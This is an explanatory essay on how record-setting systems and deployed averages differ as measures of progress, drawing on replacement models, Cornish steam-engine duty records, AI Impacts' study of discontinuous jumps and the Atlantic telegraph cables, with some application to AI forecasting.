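# Frontier records and deployed averages as measures of how fast capability arrives

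## Record series, deployed averages and the time between them

People commonly measure how far a technology has come by either the best performance any example has reached or the average performance of the examples in use. The best might be the fastest computer, the most efficient engine or the highest test score of any artificial intelligence (AI) model. The two figures usually differ because old machines stay in service after better ones appear and many buyers never choose the best machine available. The average may take years to reach a level that the best example has already passed.

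Economists were comparing best and average practice in factories by the 1930s. The comparison now also matters for AI because a forecast or a safety rule can rest on either figure. People who follow only the best models will date a new ability early and may overrate what is in general use, but they will learn of the ability late if they follow only the average.

### Reading both series off a chart

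The *record series* is the best performance that any system has achieved up to each date, so it can stay flat for years but can never fall. The *yearly best*, which can fall, is the best performance observed within a single year. The *deployed average* is the mean performance of the systems in use, weighted by how much people use each system or by how many copies of it exist.

Take an invented workshop with five machines that stamp metal parts. The owner notes their speeds, in parts per minute, for eight years.

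| Year | Yearly best | Record | Deployed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 17 | 20 | 12 |
| 5 | 24 | 24 | 14 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 | 16 |
| 7 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| 8 | 36 | 36 | 20 |

In year 4 the fastest machine ran with a worn part. The yearly best dropped to 17 while the record stayed at 20. Real industries have such years too. Carlsson (1980), in *Technical Change and Productivity in Swedish Industry in the Post-War Period*, collected engineers' figures for output per hour of labour in newly built Swedish plants in 1955, 1965 and 1975. For marine turbines the figure rose by 7.2% a year in the first decade and fell by 4.5% a year in the second, when a shipping crisis shortened production runs. A record series through those three dates would simply go flat after 1965. (Carlsson doubted that the last figure was true best practice, since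 nobody had built a new turbine plant in recent years.)

The *gap* is the vertical distance between the record and the average on one date. In year 5 it is 10 parts per minute or, as a ratio, the average is 58% of the record. The *lag* is the horizontal distance, the time between the record reaching a level and the average reaching it. The record reached 14 in year 2 and the average reached it in year 5, a lag of three years. The record reached 20 in year 3 and the average reached it in year 8, so the lag grew to five years. The lag between any two groups of systems can be measured the same way, for instance between one country's best machine and another's.

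The workshop set the newest record, 36, in year 8, and nobody can say how long the average will take to reach 36 until it does. An observer in year 8 can measure the lag only by looking back, and finds that the average now equals the record from five years earlier.

By year 3 the record was 20 parts per minute but the workshop ran at 10, so an observer with only the record might have thought the workshop was twice as fast as it was. The right-hand column alone would not have shown until year 8 that 20 parts per minute was possible.

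### Which average

The same group of machines can have several valid averages, depending on how each machine is weighted. In year 5 the five machines run at 24, 14, 12, 10 and 10 parts per minute, and counting each machine once gives an average of 14. If the fastest machine works two shifts and the others work one, weighting by hours gives 15.7, and weighting by the number of parts each machine makes gives 18.

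The average also includes the record holder, which raises it. The other four machines average 11.5, and the median of all five is 12. If the fastest machine doubled its speed to 48, the simple mean would rise from 14 to 18.8, although nothing would have changed for anyone working at the other four. The median would stay at 12, so it is the better guide to what a typical user has.

An average over deployed AI models can be weighted by, for example, users, requests or spending. Weighting by users counts someone who asks one question a week the same as a programmer who runs a model all day. Weighting by spending shifts the average towards expensive models. The choice can change the gap considerably, so estimates that use different weights are hard to compare.

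### Why the average trails: the replacement model

The simplest explanation of the gap needs only a steadily improving machine and owners who replace their stock a little at a time. Let F(t) be the performance of the newest type at time t, and let it grow at a constant rate g:

F(t) = F₀·e^(gt)

Here F₀ is the starting level. Each year owners replace a share d of the stock, always with the newest type, and they retire machines without regard to age. That share d is the *replacement rate*. Each swap lifts one machine from the average level A to the frontier level F, so the average rises at the speed

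A′ = d(F − A)

For example, if 100 machines average 10 and their owners replace ten of them with the newest type, which performs at 40, the other ninety still average 10. The new average is 13, which is the old average plus a tenth of the 30-point difference between it and the newest type.

After enough time the average settles at a constant fraction r of the frontier. To find it, put A = rF into the equation. Since F grows at rate g, the left side becomes rgF and the right side d(F − rF). Cancelling F leaves rg = d(1 − r), and so

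A/F = d/(d + g)

The lag L is how far back one must go to find the frontier at today's average, which means F(t − L) = A(t). Because F(t − L) equals F(t)·e^(−gL), the steady ratio must equal e^(−gL), and solving for L gives

L = (1/g)·ln(1 + g/d)

If g = 0.3 (the frontier improves by about 35% a year) and d = 0.1, the average settles at a quarter of the frontier and trails it by about 4.6 years.

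Average performance is only 4.6 years behind the frontier, although the machines in use are ten years old on average when owners replace a tenth of the stock each year. The lag is shorter than the average age because the few newest machines are so much better than the rest that they dominate the mean. The median machine in this stock is 6.9 years old and performs at one eighth of the frontier, which is half the mean.

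Real values of g and d can be quite different. *Accounting for Growth* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 2001) uses an equation of the same form for a country's stock of equipment, in which new investment, multiplied by the current state of equipment technology, adds to the stock and depreciation subtracts from it. For the post-war United States, the paper puts the improvement of equipment at 4% a year and depreciation at 12.4%. If depreciation stands in for replacement, the model gives the first row below. The other rows are invented.

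| Frontier growth g | Replacement rate d | Average ÷ frontier | Lag, years | Settling time 1/(d + g), years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.124 | 0.76 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

Gap and lag need separate names because they can move in opposite directions, as a comparison of the second and fourth rows shows. When the frontier moves faster and the replacement rate stays the same, the gap in performance widens while the lag in years shrinks.

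The first row's ratio of 0.76 puts the frontier about a third above the average, but Greenwood and Jovanovic also note that the best plants in an industry can be two, three or more times as productive as the average plant. Gradual replacement at those rates explains only a small part of a gap that wide.

Once the ratio has settled, both series grow at the same rate g. An analyst who had only the deployed average would get the pace of progress right but the level wrong, by a factor of four in the second row. The absolute difference between the series keeps growing, since a constant ratio between two rising numbers means a rising difference. Førsund and Hjalmarsson (1978) report in *Technical Progress and Structural Efficiency of Swedish Dairy Plants* that the difference between best and average practice increased, but the average lost ground only if the ratio also fell.

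The frontier and the average stop growing at the same rate when the frontier speeds up. The ratio r then follows r′ = d − (d + g)r and approaches its new steady value over a time of about 1/(d + g). Suppose g jumps from 0.3 to 0.6 while d stays at 0.1. On the day of the jump, the average is still growing at 0.3. Its growth rate is 0.41 after one year, 0.49 after two and 0.54 after three. The acceleration therefore appears in the record as soon as new machines come out, but only gradually in the average. Because both series are noisy in real data, an analyst might want two or three years of averages before believing in the change. The delay is much longer with the slow rates of heavy equipment, as the six years in the table's first row suggest.

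A growing stock behaves like one with faster replacement, because added machines, like replacements, are of the newest type. If the stock grows at rate n, d + n replaces d in all the formulas. American factories fit this pattern. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite the historian Paul David's finding that rapidly expanding industries, such as tobacco and fabricated metal, tended to adopt electricity first.

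### Maywald's forecast and Salter's old machines

Economists compared best and average practice before they had such equations. According to Førsund and Hjalmarsson's *Dynamic Analysis of Structural Change and Productivity Measurement* (2008), Åkerman (1931) and Mitchell (1937) described an industry by comparing its average use of labour or energy with that of its best plants. Maywald (1957) used current best practice to forecast how much labour or fuel the whole industry would need once its average caught up, and used the lag to forecast when that would happen.

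In the workshop, the record reached 24 in year 5 and the latest known lag is five years, so the average should reach 24 in year 10. The method's weakness is that it requires a constant lag. If frontier growth doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 and replacement stays at 0.1, the steady lag falls from 4.6 years to 3.2, and a forecaster who keeps using the old lag will predict that the average reaches a given level later than it does.

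In a 1959 article, W. E. G. Salter wrote that most output "is the result of past techniques and investment decisions", a line quoted in Gort and Boddy's *Vintage Effects and the Time Path of Investment in Production Relations* (1967). Salter's *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960) explained why old plants survive. The owner of an existing plant has already paid for it, and gains by running it as long as the selling price covers wages, energy and materials. A new plant has to cover those costs and the cost of its capital too. When new plants open, the price falls, and the plant with the highest running costs closes. A gap between the best plants and the average therefore arises even when owners act sensibly.

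Bloch and Madden (1995), in *Productivity growth in Australian manufacturing*, put Salter's account into continuous time. Machines last exactly m years, and the labour that the newest type needs per unit of output falls at a rate θ. With steady investment, the ratio of average output per worker to that of the newest machines is

θm/(e^(θm) − 1)

For θ = 0.3 and a life of ten years, this is 0.16. Weighting the same machines by output instead of by workers gives 0.32, because old machines need many more workers to make the same quantity of goods.

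Salter's theory also treats a machine's life, m, as the owner's choice. In competitive equilibrium the running cost of the oldest machine equals the full cost of the newest, which gives e^(θm) = 1 + (capital cost ÷ labour cost), with both costs measured at a new plant. Faster progress makes owners scrap machines sooner, so if the two costs are equal, the ratio of average to newest stays at ln 2, or 0.69, however fast the frontier moves. The replacement model with a fixed d instead predicts that faster progress widens the gap. Which prediction is closer to the truth depends on whether replacement can speed up with the frontier. That speed-up is limited because, as Greenwood and Jovanovic point out, an economy can produce only so much new equipment at a time.

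Bloch and Madden tested their version on 34 Australian industries, using average growth rates from 1954–55 to 1981–82. Output per worker grew faster in industries with faster technical change, as the model predicts. But the model also requires a coefficient of exactly one on each explanatory variable, and their statistical tests rejected this requirement. In the regressions without a constant term, the estimated coefficients on technical change were 0.62 and 0.78. The discrepancy may be partly due to the capital figures, which official statisticians had calculated using assumptions that conflict with the model.

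### What the replacement model leaves out

Many buyers never choose the best, so suppose new purchases perform on average at a fraction c of the frontier. The steady ratio becomes c·d/(d + g), and the lag grows by (1/g)·ln(1/c). With c = 0.5 and the earlier values of g and d, the average falls from a quarter of the frontier to an eighth, and the lag rises from 4.6 years to 6.9. Greenwood and Jovanovic list several reasons for holding back: skilled operators are scarce at first, early adopters' experience helps those who wait, and some firms do not know the new machine exists or suits them.

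The first American diesel locomotive entered service in 1925, but diesels made up half of the locomotives in use only around 1951 or 1952. They took twelve years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual level of adoption, so most of the delay came before the switch was well under way. A model in which every buyer takes the newest type from the first day leaves out this delay.

Owners also improve machines they already have. Gort and Boddy's main objection to Salter was that more than 90% of capital spending in American manufacturing went to existing plants, where new equipment had to work alongside old. A plant can improve even without new equipment. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite David's study of a cotton mill, Lawrence No. 2, where output per hour grew by 2.3% a year between 1836 and 1856 although the mill added no new equipment. If existing machines improve at a rate u, the steady ratio becomes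 d/(d + g − u). An upgrade rate of 0.1 would raise the average in the main example from a quarter of the frontier to a third.

New machines may perform poorly at first. Greenwood and Jovanovic simulated an economy in which the rate at which equipment improves rises from 3.5% to 5% a year, but workers must learn the new technology and firms adopt it slowly. Output per worker first drops below its old path and takes about thirty years to cross it again. Without the learning, this takes ten years less. In the replacement model, the average responds late to an acceleration but never dips. Averages could therefore mislead an observer more than that model implies, and the observer might mistake the start of a boom for a slump.

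Software departs from the model in the opposite direction. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can replace it with a better one overnight for every user of the service. The deployed average therefore rises in steps and depends little on the age of anyone's equipment. The remaining gap between the record and the average comes mostly from prices and from which model the company offers to whom.

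### Three dates that forecasts confuse

People who disagree about when AI will reach some level often confuse events that lie years apart. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three such events in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. A capability exists when the first system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include it. Societal transformation begins when the capability measurably affects things like productivity, jobs or national security on a large scale.

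A record series shows when a capability first existed, provided it includes systems the public has not seen, while a deployed average tracks deployment. Neither shows when society changes, because that also depends on how people reorganise their work around the new tool. In American factories, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity.

Computer scientists usually forecast the first date and economists the last. As Sarma and colleagues observe, someone who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires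 deployment, was 2116. The 69-year gap is not a reliable estimate of the lag because, according to the review, wording alone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

The lag for electricity is also a doubtful guide to AI. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and that capable AI systems might help speed their own deployment. They advise governments to tie safety and security measures to the first date, because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people have it. The important interval for these measures is warning time, from a visible sign that a capability exists to the date when it can cause harm. Labour and education policy can follow the later economic effects, which leave more time to watch and adjust.

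## Cornish steam engines, 1811 to 1838

Cornwall, in south-west England, had rich copper and tin mines that flooded unless steam engines pumped them out. It had no coal, so the mines burned expensive coal shipped from Wales. From 1811 the mine owners paid an inspector to measure how much work each engine got from its coal and to publish the results every month. These reports let us follow both the best and the average engine for decades.

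### How the inspector measured an engine

The inspector reported each engine's *duty*, the number of pounds of water it raised by one foot for each bushel of coal it burned. James Watt introduced this measure, according to Pole (1844) in *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*. Watt's firm, Boulton and Watt, charged Cornish mines a third of the money that its engines saved on coal compared with the older type, so it needed to know how much coal each engine used for a given amount of pumping. The formula is

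duty = (weight of water in the pumps × length of stroke × number of strokes) ÷ bushels of coal

Suppose an engine's pumps hold 50,000 pounds of water and raise it 8 feet at each stroke. If the engine makes 200,000 strokes in a month and burns 2,000 bushels of coal, its duty is 40 million foot-pounds per bushel.

Joel Lean, the first inspector, read the number of strokes from a locked counter to which only he had the key. He calculated the weight of water from the size of the pumps and took the amount of coal from the mine's accounts.

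The reports followed a decade of neglect, as Nuvolari (2004) recounts in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*. Boulton and Watt left Cornwall after Watt's patent expired in 1800, and the mine owners, glad to stop paying the firm, let standards slip. In 1811 a group of mine managers chose Lean, a respected fellow manager, to inspect the engines. They wanted to see which designs worked best and to make the engineers compete. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they could profit when information from one mine helped another. Lean died in 1812, but his family continued the publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, for most of the century.

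Mine owners could check the savings in their own accounts. At Dolcoath, a large mine, the coal bill fell from £11,180 in 1811 to £4,593 in 1823, even though the mine was running more engines. Better care of old engines explains only part of this saving, because coal had become slightly cheaper and Dolcoath had installed a much more efficient engine in 1816.

### Watt's verdict on the Herland engine

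Engineers had tested Cornish engines before Lean did. Pole reports that seventeen of Watt's engines had an average duty of 19.6 million in 1793, but a survey of 21 engines in 1798 found an average of only 15.8 million. The best of them, at the Herland mine, had a duty of about 27 million. Watt visited it, experimented on it and pronounced it perfect. Pole also passes on a story that Watt declared no further improvement could be expected.

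This was believable because progress until then had been slow. The best figure had grown by about 1% a year since Watt obtained 21.6 million in 1776. But Watt was judging low-pressure engines like his own, and even these could still improve. Stray Park, an engine built by his firm, had a duty of 16 million when Lean first reported on it in 1811. After three years of monthly reports, it averaged 32 million over twelve months. By 1828 the best engine in Cornwall, which used high-pressure steam, had reached 77 million.

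The Herland record also depended on which readings people believed, because two other engines in the 1798 survey had figures of 29.7 and 28.2 million that contemporaries suspected were mistaken. Watt had calculated that a new way of using steam would raise duty to 26 million in the 1780s, but Lean found no record of any engine achieving this, according to a passage on Grace's Guide, a website about industrial history. Because a record rests on a single machine, one wrong reading can distort the series for years.

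### The two series compared

Joel Lean's son Thomas and a brother compiled a table of yearly figures for the British Association, a scientific society. The first four columns below are from that table, and the last two come from comparing the table's figures with one another and with Watt's. Duty is in millions.

| Year | Engines reported | Average duty | Best duty that year | Best ÷ average | Lag, years |
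|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 29 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 1.35 | 37 |
| 1820 | 46 | 28.7 | 41.3 | 1.44 | 6 |
| 1826 | 51 | 30.5 | 45.2 | 1.48 | 12 |
| 1828 | 57 | 37.1 | 76.8 | 2.07 | 11 |
| 1830 | 56 | 43.3 | 78.0 | 1.80 | 6 |
| 1835 | 51 | 47.8 | 91.7 | 1.92 | 8 |
| 1838 | 61 | 48.7 | 84.2 | 1.73 | 11 |

For example, the best engine passed the 1830 average in 1824, a lag of 6 years, and the 1838 average in 1827, a lag of 11 years. The 37-year lag in the first row is measured from Watt's engine of 1776. The average passed the Herland engine's 27 million only in 1820, 22 years after Watt's visit. After that, the lag stayed between 6 and 12 years.

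The lag between the record and the average varied so much because the record rose unevenly. Between 1817 and 1826 the best duty rose only from 41.6 million to about 45 million, so once the average began to climb, it quickly passed nine years of records. As a result, the lag was only six years in 1830, even though the best engine still had 1.8 times the average duty.

A forecaster who applied Maywald's method in 1830, assuming the six-year lag would continue, would have expected the average to reach 78 million in 1836. It was actually 46.6 million that year. The average passed 50 million in the early 1840s and later declined without reaching 78 million. Lags calculated from past data therefore leave out the advances that never spread.

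The best column shows the highest duty in each year, which fell after 1835, while the record stayed at 91.7 million. An engine's duty changed with the amount of water in the mine, the quality of the coal and the wear on its parts. The ratio of best to average in 1838 was 1.73 using that year's best and 1.88 using the record. The average rose by only 2% after 1835, so most of the apparent narrowing came from the fall in the yearly best.

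### What opened the gap after 1826

Between 1826 and 1828 the best duty rose by 70% and the average by 22%. The basic design behind the jump was more than ten years old. In the 1810s Richard Trevithick and Arthur Woolf had built engines that used high-pressure steam *expansively*. Steam entered the cylinder only during the first part of the stroke. A valve then closed, and the trapped steam expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way, so the engine got more work from the same amount of steam.

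Trevithick's engines had one cylinder and Woolf's had two. When new engines of each type were compared at the Wheal Alfred mine in 1825, both had a duty of a little over 40 million. Cornish engineers then settled on the single cylinder, which was cheaper to build and maintain.

The next advance was insulation. Samuel Grose covered the cylinder, boiler and steam pipes of an engine at Wheal Hope, and its duty passed 60 million. His larger engine at Wheal Towan passed 80 million. In the early 1830s engineers raised duty further by closing the steam valve earlier in the stroke.

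High pressure explains only a small part of the total improvement. Nuvolari cites the historian Donald Cardwell's calculation that an ideal engine using the hotter steam of a Cornish engine would be about 40% more efficient than one running at Watt's temperatures. Yet in an 1835 trial the engine at Fowey Consols reached a duty of 125 million, more than four times that of Watt's best, so most of the gain must have come from reducing many small losses. Contemporaries could not fully explain the improvement. In a letter of December 1828, printed in F. Trevithick's *Life of Richard Trevithick*, Richard Trevithick wrote that there was "something which as yet has not been accounted for" in the duty of the best engines.

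An observer who saw only the average would have noticed the change a year or two late. The best duty jumped 32% in 1827, but the average rose only 5%. That was hard to tell from ordinary variation, since the average had risen 13% in 1825 and fallen 5% the next year. The acceleration became clear when the average rose 16% in 1828 and 12% in 1829. Even then, the observer could not have inferred from an average of 42 million that an engine could reach 77 million.

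### What closed part of it

Other engineers could read about Grose's results and copy them. In October 1827 Woolf moved the single-cylinder engine from Wheal Alfred to another mine and added Grose's insulation. Its duty rose from a little over 40 million to more than 60 million. Earlier refits had achieved less. Between 1816 and 1818 William Sims added small high-pressure cylinders to several old Watt engines, which raised their duty to between 30 and 40 million.

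Patents rarely prevented copying. Nuvolari found in *Data for engineering design* that Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4% before 1813 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852. The county nevertheless led the country in efficient pumping engines. Grose did not patent his insulation, although the scientist Davies Gilbert advised him to.

Nuvolari divided the growth of average duty between 1814 and 1835 into the effects of new engines, changes to existing engines and other causes. In each seven-year period, new engines contributed more than twice as much as improvements to existing ones. The calculation may overstate the difference because it could count an old engine moved to another mine as new, but the difference is large enough that new engines probably did contribute more. Better upkeep and refits could therefore quickly close part of the gap between the average engine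 and the best, but the rest had to wait until mines bought new engines.

Publication could also widen the gap between the best and average duty by rewarding records. Until 1848, engineers with a higher best duty tended to be in charge of more engines, but the average duty of an engineer's engines was not significantly correlated with how many he had. An engineer who wanted more work therefore had good reason to concentrate on one outstanding engine.

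Matching the record was not always worthwhile. When engineers took expansion to extremes, high-pressure steam hit the piston with a shock at each stroke and strained the pumps. The *West Briton*, a Cornish newspaper, later argued that coal savings above a duty of 70 million cost too much in wear and breakages. After the 1840s engineers accepted a lower duty so that their engines would last longer.

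### How far to trust the figures

The measurement method overstated duty. It assumed full pumps, but when engineers measured the water directly at three mines, they found about 4%, 7.6% and 13.5% less than the calculated amount. Nuvolari reports that contemporaries put the usual excess at 4% to 10%. An 1816 test found strokes about 4% shorter than the reported length, and an 1839 test found that a counter recorded 2.5% too many strokes. If an engine had all three errors, with the water overstated by 10%, a reported duty of 48.7 million would really have been about 41.5 million.

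Errors that affected every engine equally would leave the ratio of best to average unchanged. But the engine at the top of the list was more likely than the others to have benefited from an error, so the true gap between best and average may have been somewhat smaller than reported.

Some people suspected favouritism. In September 1827, while Woolf and Grose were competing for the highest duty, Thomas and John Lean began to publish separate reports. The historian Bridget Howard suggests that John objected to Thomas favouring Woolf. Nuvolari compared the duties of the engines in John's reports during the four months before and after the split and found no major change. This makes widespread manipulation unlikely, though it doesn't rule out manipulation of the figures for engines that stayed in Thomas's reports. The managers at Consolidated Mines also kept their own daily counts, which the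 mine owner John Taylor said closely matched the monthly figures.

A larger problem is that owners chose whether to take part. Thomas Lean's 1834 survey found 105 pumping engines, of which only 52% appeared in the reports. By 1838 the share had fallen to 40% of 153 engines. Both surveys missed some engines. These shares conflict with Lean's evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, printed by Partington, that nearly all the miners in Cornwall employed him. Owners were most likely to report large engines, which burned the most coal and tended to have higher duties. In 1838 the reports covered two thirds of engines with cylinders 80 to 90 inches across but only a quarter of those between 20 and 30 inches.

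The true Cornish average was therefore probably lower than the published one. If the 50 unreported engines of 1834 averaged 30 million, for instance, the county average would have been about 39 million instead of 47.8 million. The best engine would then have been 2.3 times as good as the average instead of 1.9 times.

The average could also move because different engines were reported, even if each engine performed as before. In 1836 the number of reported engines rose from 51 to 61, and the average fell from 47.8 to 46.6 million. Adding ten engines that averaged about 40 million would have been enough to cause that fall.

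### Why the rest of Britain kept older engines

Even Cornwall's average was far ahead of ordinary practice elsewhere. Two estimates from 1842 put the coal consumption of Manchester's mill engines at 10.5 and 15 pounds per horsepower-hour. With a bushel weighing 94 pounds, these figures correspond to duties of about 18 and 12 million. The better figure was still below what Watt had obtained from a pumping engine in 1776. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mills, because spinning cotton requires smooth rotation and a Cornish pumping engine moved in powerful, uneven strokes. Engineers could smooth the motion with two cylinders, as Woolf had done, but they lost some efficiency.

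Cheap coal gave mill owners little reason to switch to high-pressure engines. High-pressure boilers cost more, so a mill had to save enough on fuel to recover the extra cost. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that around 1835 a new high-pressure mill engine paid for itself only where coal cost more than 12 shillings a ton. Coal in the northern manufacturing districts had been cheaper than that since the early 1820s.

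Nuvolari used one manufacturer's prices for 1841 to recalculate the coal price above which a high-pressure engine was worth buying. A 40-horsepower low-pressure engine cost £4.05 a year per horsepower, and a two-cylinder high-pressure engine cost £4.93. The low-pressure engine burned 14 pounds of coal an hour per horsepower, while the high-pressure engine burned 5. For a mill that ran 3,800 hours a year, the coal savings covered the extra cost if coal cost more than about one shilling a ton, so the high-pressure engine was the better purchase almost anywhere.

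An owner who already had a working low-pressure engine had less reason to switch, as Salter's theory predicts. On the same figures, replacing it paid only if coal cost more than about 6 shillings and 6 pence a ton.

In France, coal cost at least 28 shillings a ton in the 1830s, and factories had adopted Woolf's two-cylinder engine much earlier. A witness told Parliament in 1824 that Woolf's former partner had already installed about 300 of the engines there.

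Coal cost even more in London than in Cornwall, so fuel prices cannot explain London's delay. Many London engineers did not believe the Cornish reports. In 1838 G. H. Palmer used the accepted theory of heat to argue that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, although the average reported engine in Cornwall had passed that level in 1832.

That same year the East London Waterworks bought a second-hand Cornish engine, on condition that the seller pay a penalty if the engine failed to maintain a duty of 90 million for twelve months. Thomas Wicksteed, the engineer who had recommended it, measured 90.8 million, compared with 40 million for a Boulton and Watt engine.

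## Sudden jumps in historical performance records

The best Cornish engine's duty rose by 70% in two years after barely changing for a decade. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for similar jumps across the history of technology to judge whether one might happen in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, most of them records such as the tallest building or the most powerful explosive.

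### Turning a jump into years

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched online for steep-looking graphs, then kept the cases for which they could find data. Because they looked for abrupt trends instead of sampling at random, their results give at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are.

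To measure a jump, the researchers asked how long the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800. The rise of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. It took five years, so the jump is 95 years.

The size of a jump depends on the curve that researchers draw through the earlier points. The best Cornish duty rose from 26.4 million in 1813 to 45.2 million in 1826, then to 76.8 million in 1828. The 1828 figure was about 20 years ahead of a straight line through the first two figures, but only 11 years ahead of a curve with constant percentage growth. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fits the same data.

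Because of this uncertainty, a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke an established trend. The group found 88 jumps of more than ten years, but only ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century.

| Year | Event | Measure | Jump, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
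| 1858 | First Atlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second working Atlantic cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop Atlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
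| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Large, clear jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend, and 26 of the 38 trends had none. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by as much as ten years of progress at the previous rate.

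Some jumps came from gradual progress that the chosen measure left out. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. The first to do so averaged 106 knots, so the speed record for crossing the Atlantic reflected sixteen years of improvement all at once. Anyone who followed aeroplanes' speed and range on shorter flights could have predicted this jump.

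A jump can also mark the start of faster growth. The highest working temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

### The Atlantic cables of 1858 and 1866

Before August 1858, every message between Europe and North America went by ship, which took about ten days. That month, two ships finished laying a telegraph cable between Ireland and Newfoundland. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* compares the fastest systems that could carry a 140-character message, whether or not anyone sent one.

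A rough calculation shows how a jump of 2,085 years can arise. A ship that covered 3,000 nautical miles in ten days travelled at 12.5 knots. According to PBS's *How the Early Cable Was Used*, the first cable took 16½ hours to carry a 99-word message from Queen Victoria, or ten minutes a word. At that rate, a 140-character message, about 25 words, would take just over four hours to cross 2,050 miles of cable, a speed of about 490 knots. If ships had been gaining slightly less than a quarter of a knot a year, the increase of nearly 480 knots would equal 2,085 years of progress.

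The 1866 cable carried about eight words a minute, so the same message took three minutes and travelled at about 39,000 knots. That gain was eighty times as large as the gain from the 1858 cable, but it equalled fewer years of progress at the earlier rate. This is probably because the earlier trend now included the 1858 cable, which greatly raised that rate.

The first figure is also uncertain. An 1858 newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand puts the time for the Queen's message to reach Newfoundland at 67 minutes, and the sixteen hours may have been the time needed to send a copy back. Using 67 minutes would make the jump about fifteen times larger. There may have been no jump for long messages, because at ten minutes a word, a ship would have been faster for messages over about 1,440 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies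 each communication system's capacity by the distance it covered and finds no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015.

Hardly anyone could use the first cable, because it soon failed and the company never opened it to the public. *Cabot Strait Cable and 1857-58 Atlantic Cables* dates the first clear message to 13 August and the final failure to 20 October. In other accounts, the cable worked for only three to six weeks. Operators sent 732 messages. The British government used two of them to cancel orders for regiments in Canada to sail home, which saved at least £50,000.

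For the next eight years the record was still the speed of a cable that no longer worked, while the yearly best fell back to the speed of ships. Steamer crews threw barrels of mail overboard off Newfoundland, and a boat collected them so that telegraph operators on land could send on the news. Investors lost confidence, and some writers suggested that the cable had been a hoax. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, argues that people did not anticipate the success of 1866 because a decade of setbacks had left them unsure whether the technology could ever work.

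The permanent connection opened in late July 1866. According to PBS, a telegram cost ten dollars a word with a ten-word minimum, so the cheapest message cost $100, about ten weeks' pay for a skilled worker. Scientific American's *Cost to Message London Is “Exorbitant”* reprints an August 1866 complaint about a charge of $120 in gold for twenty words, which is less per word but still far more than most people could afford. The cable carried about 50 messages a day, and businesses sent roughly 90% of them.

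In three months of 1867, customers sent 2,772 commercial messages, which used 5% of the cable's capacity. The owners then halved the price to $46.80 for ten words. Daily revenue rose from $2,500 to $2,800, so traffic must have more than doubled, but almost 90% of the capacity was still unused. A French company opened a competing cable in 1869, and rates began to fall. By 1900 there were fifteen cables.

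At first, even a working cable barely changed the average delivery time. Suppose ships carried 10,000 letters a day, an invented figure, alongside the 50 telegrams. If letters took ten days and telegrams one, the average delivery time would have fallen from 10 days to 9.96. The average speed, however, would have risen from 12.5 knots to more than 200, because each telegram crossed the ocean thousands of times faster than a letter. Most messages still went by ship, so delivery time better reflects what most senders experienced.

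But counting messages equally misses the cable's early effect on trade. The cotton exchanges in New York and Liverpool gave merchants the latest telegraphed prices for free, so one expensive telegram could inform a whole market. Steinwender found that the delay in news between the two countries fell from 7–15 days to one day. She also estimated that the average difference in cotton prices between the two cities fell from 2.56 to 1.65 pence a pound and that average daily exports rose by 37%, as reported in *The Great Telegraph Breakthrough of 1866* (Fessenden, 2018).

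Going by the record alone, fast transatlantic communication arrived in August 1858. Cotton merchants got it eight years later, and people who wrote private letters waited much longer. But anyone tracking only the speed of the average letter would have missed a large change in the cotton trade in 1866.

### Records with little bearing on ordinary use

The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars appeared and by 164 miles per hour a year afterward. AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate when it compared these records with a single linear trend, but it found jumps of 12 to 25 years when it split them into several trends.

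Neither result is much of a guide to ordinary travel. Nobody could drive a jet car to work, and drivers' speeds depended on roads, traffic and speed limits. Anyone could send a message over a better telegraph cable once the price fell, but ordinary drivers had no use for a jet car. When ordinary people can't use the technology that set a record, the average may never catch up.

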